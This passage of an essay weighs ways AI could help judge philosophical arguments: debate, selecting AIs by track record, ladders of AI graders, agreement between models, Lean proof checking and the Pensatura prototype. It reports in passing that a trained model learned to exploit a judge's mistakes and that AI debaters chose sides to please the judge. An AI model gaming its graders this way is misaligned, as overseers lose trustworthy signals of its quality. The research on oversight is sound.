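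Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win under these rules without much more computing power than the opponent. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which three of them found and fixed. But the honest debater must have a "stable" argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument based on ten separate considerations is stable if most of them could fail without changing the conclusion. A 40-step argument about infinite well-being, in which every step has to hold, usually isn't stable, so it would tend to lose under these rules even if it were sound.

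Every version of debate eventually reaches a claim that a person has to judge. In the debate over Epicurus's argument, this happens as soon as the critic brings up the betrayed woman. Neither side has hidden anything, and together they have found the right point of disagreement, but the judge still has to decide whether an undiscovered betrayal harms anyone.

### Debating questions without an answer key

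Researchers could measure judges' accuracy in these experiments only because they already knew who committed the crime or what the story said. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They couldn't measure accuracy, so they first found out which side each model favoured and then had an AI judge decide which side won.

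As Jones's team had suspected, models won more often when they argued for the side they already favoured. This is a serious problem for debate in ethics. If most models favour Epicurus, his side may win more debates for that reason alone. Strangely, when a second AI compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those against the model's own view higher. So the AI that judged the debates, the AI that compared the arguments, or both were responding to something other than quality.

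When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality, even though the team had designed that personality to clash with the model's own view. This strategy makes sense for a debater rewarded only for winning. In philosophy, where the judge's intuitions often decide the question, it could turn debate into a contest to guess what the judge already thinks.

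Researchers could test debate by inserting a mistake in half of a set of philosophical arguments and having two AIs debate whether each argument contains one. Because the researchers would know where they had put the mistakes, they could score judges on those mistakes. If judges found them more often after a debate, we would know that debate helps people check philosophical reasoning, but not whether it helps them judge premises that philosophers dispute.

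### Choosing an AI by its track record

The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested avoiding human judges for the hard part. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers train several very capable AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules for forming beliefs. The AIs might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, how strongly they prefer simple theories to ones that fit every case, or whether they trust reactions to particular cases more than general principles. The developers test all of them on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They then ask the most successful AIs about philosophy and trust their answers.

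This would give an AI's method the kind of track record that Goldman looked for in experts. The plan assumes that the best way to form beliefs about checkable questions is also the best way for uncheckable ones.

The plan has a problem if two AIs differ only in ways that don't affect the test. Say they have the same record in mathematics and forecasting, but one treats the reaction to the betrayed woman as strong evidence and the other dismisses it. They will disagree about Epicurus, and their records give us no reason to prefer either.

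The test could also select the wrong AIs. Untrained intuition is often poor in physics, as the canoe puzzle showed, so testing on physics would favour AIs that put little weight on how things seem. Such an AI might then dismiss the intuition about the betrayed woman as misleading. But if moral intuitions are more like a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical, which linguists treat as good evidence, ignoring them would be a mistake. Testing on linguistics might well favour different AIs. The developers would need a view on whether moral intuitions are evidence before they could choose the test, and that is one of the disagreements that make philosophy hard to check.

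Bentham's Bulldog raises a related objection, that reasoning may not lead to the right moral view unless it starts from the right intuitions. The reply is that very capable AIs would probably have better intuitions than people. For example, people often respond about as strongly to a thousand deaths as to a million, because they can't picture either number, and a superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't do that. This is a fair point about errors that everyone recognises as errors, but it helps less with the belief that parents owe more to their own children, because philosophers disagree about whether that belief is a bias or a moral truth.

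The results from Cooper's and Chiu's teams are mixed on whether skill carries over, and neither team compared different ways of forming beliefs.

Researchers could test part of the assumption now by picking the constitution that does best in mathematics and forecasting, then checking whether it also does best in history or linguistics. If success didn't carry over even between checkable subjects, there would be little reason to expect it to carry over to ethics. Researchers could also train an AI only on texts from before 1800 and ask it questions that were philosophical then but that science has since settled, such as whether matter is made of atoms. Good results would be only somewhat encouraging, because the questions science has settled are the ones that turned out to be checkable.

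### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they agree with the graders. Developers use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The ladder works only if graders can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. People often can. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, was very good, though few could have written his books. But most of those readers knew his reputation before they opened one, so it would be better evidence if they could pick his unpublished drafts out of a pile by weaker philosophers.

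Kenton's experiment is a useful test of a single rung, though in mathematics. The judge could solve only 67% of the problems itself, but its verdicts helped train a model that solved 73%, so it could recognise some correct solutions that it could not produce. The model's accuracy then fell as it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which the researchers could see because they had the answers. On a philosophical ladder, nobody would know when to stop training, because the grades the AI received would keep improving whether its reasoning got better or worse. Adding a critic delayed the decline, which suggests combining the ladder with debate.

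The size of each step matters too. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues tested ways of overseeing AI in four games in 2025 and found that all of them worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger, though debate worked best for a given gap in ability. Smaller steps should therefore be safer, but more of them are needed. If each generation's grades correlate at 0.9 with the previous generation's, and each adds new errors of its own, the tenth generation's grades correlate at only 0.9^10, or about 0.35, with the philosophers' grades. Some change is intended, since later graders should see things that the philosophers missed, but the philosophers couldn't tell from the grades alone whether the standard had improved or gone wrong.

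Grading for skill could also lead to more than one moral theory. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, in which case no one could choose between them by grading for skill. The reply is that enough skill in biology lets people see that evolution is true, and enough skill in philosophy may likewise reveal which moral theories are true. But biologists also had evidence from fossils and later DNA. Logical positivism would be a closer comparison, since philosophers gave it up because of argument alone, but those arguments didn't show which theory was true.

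### When different models reach the same answer

Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several different methods and trusting the answers on which they agree. If the AIs are finding the truth, their answers should converge.

Models could also converge for other reasons. As the formula for correlated advisers implies, extra models add little when they tend to make the same mistakes. In Carro's 2026 study, larger groups of AI judges were not significantly more accurate, whereas debate combined with a confidence-weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 46% to 65%. In some AI groups, models in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, so discussion could produce agreement by removing correct views.

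In Carro's earlier study of moral questions, the models consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted. This agreement is hard to interpret. It may reflect a moral truth, but developers train their models not to help people break the law, which would produce the same agreement. Putting the law first also seems wrong for someone in 1850 who had promised to hide a person escaping from slavery.

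Agreement between AI models is stronger evidence for a conclusion when their training made them likely to disagree. Developers could train one AI to start as a committed utilitarian and another as a committed Kantian, then have each examine the best arguments on both sides. If both came to accept the same view of promises, their starting theories couldn't explain the agreement. Developers could also train models on separate collections of text, such as one mostly from European philosophy and another mostly from Indian philosophy. In both tests the training text would still come from people, so a mistake that nearly all humans make could go undetected.

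### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem of unreliable judges because an argument's prose can't influence it. Someone writes the premises, the conclusion and each step between them in a formal language, and Lean checks whether every step follows.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on more than 300 open problems. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the manuscripts were "so horribly written" that people needed an AI's help to read them, but that there was a lot to learn from them. A badly written proof can still settle a question, and the proof checker Lean can confirm one that hardly anyone can read. Philosophers have no such check, so if they were given 722 unreadable essays about death, they could find the good ones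 only by struggling through them.

Weinberg thinks some philosophical problems are like mathematical ones. Examples include whether an argument is valid, what a belief implies, and which theories are compatible. He notes that most philosophical "solutions" have the form "if this is true, then so is that", and he expects AI to be very good at finding them.

We can see how useful this is with infinite well-being. Imagine an endless line of people, infinitely many of them happy and infinitely many unhappy, and consider two rules:

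1. If a change makes someone better off and nobody worse off, the result is better.
2. If a change only rearranges who is happy and who isn't, the result is neither better nor worse.

If one unhappy person becomes happy, the new world is better by the first rule. But it still has infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, so we could also have reached it by having people in the old world trade places. By the second rule, then, it isn't better. The two rules can't both be true, as Lean could confirm. This is progress because anyone who accepted both rules now has to give one up, though the proof doesn't show which.

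Lean also doesn't check what the formal terms mean. In Epicurus's argument, "experiences" could mean that the person is aware of something, or that the thing makes a difference to what the person experiences. Suppose a letter offering a woman her dream job gets lost in the post. She is never aware of the loss, yet it seems bad for her, so the first premise looks false if "experiences" means awareness. The premise looks better in the second sense, because the letter would have changed her life. But the second premise is then false, because being dead changes what a person experiences by ending it.

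Lean will accept the argument if a translator uses one symbol for both senses, and reject it if she uses a different symbol in each premise. Having to choose exposes an ambiguity that a smooth essay could hide. But Lean can't determine which translation captures what Epicurus meant, or which sense matters for whether something is bad for a person. Cooper and colleagues point out that whether a formal definition faithfully represents an ordinary concept is itself a conceptual question.

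A formal check can make an argument more persuasive than it should be. A reader who sees that a computer has verified an essay's reasoning may not ask who chose the premises, and Lean would also verify the argument that penguins aren't birds because all birds fly and penguins don't.

### Pensatura

Pensatura, a prototype by Clay and Ontiveros, combines several of these checks. For each question, it runs many AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an overall answer. It keeps the results so that later inquiries can challenge or extend them. Each claim about how premises support a conclusion can have its own grounds. Pensatura stores interpretations of a philosopher alongside rival readings, and separates what an author argued from later improvements. The system includes Lean and tools for estimating probabilities.

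An entry for Epicurus might therefore list his two premises, the two senses of "experiences" as rival readings, and the lost letter and the betrayed woman as objections to the first premise. A reader could see which objections the system had considered and how it had answered them. This addresses one of the worst problems with AI essays, which is that readers can't tell what was left out on purpose, but it doesn't help with objections the system never thought of.

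The prototype currently covers philosophical questions about AI research. Clay gives the example of a laboratory deciding how much authority to give an AI system that helped design the tests used to assess it. So far, the main evidence of the prototype's quality is Clay's own judgment that it is more impressive than he imagined possible in 2019. He is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success, so outsiders don't yet have an agreed standard to test it against. Weinberg, who published the post, is ambivalent about the project and doubts its assumption that philosophy is about producing answers.

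Scale may be a bigger obstacle than the format. Clay says the system already uses about two billion tokens a day and expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Even if only one token in a thousand ended up in the permanent record, today's usage would add roughly 1.5 million words a day, which would take one person about 100 hours to read. No reader could check that, so people would have to rely on AI to flag the entries that need attention. A flaw that neither the system nor its critics could find would stay in the record and support later conclusions.

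Clay and Ontiveros could test for this by having outside philosophers insert false premises and bad support claims into the record without telling the system. They could then count how many of these flaws the system catches with its own objections and measure how far the rest spread into later answers. They could also ask the same question many times from scratch and see how often the answer changes. If Pensatura's answer agreed with Epicurus in half of the runs and disagreed in the other half, a charity or laboratory would have little reason to act on whichever answer it got.
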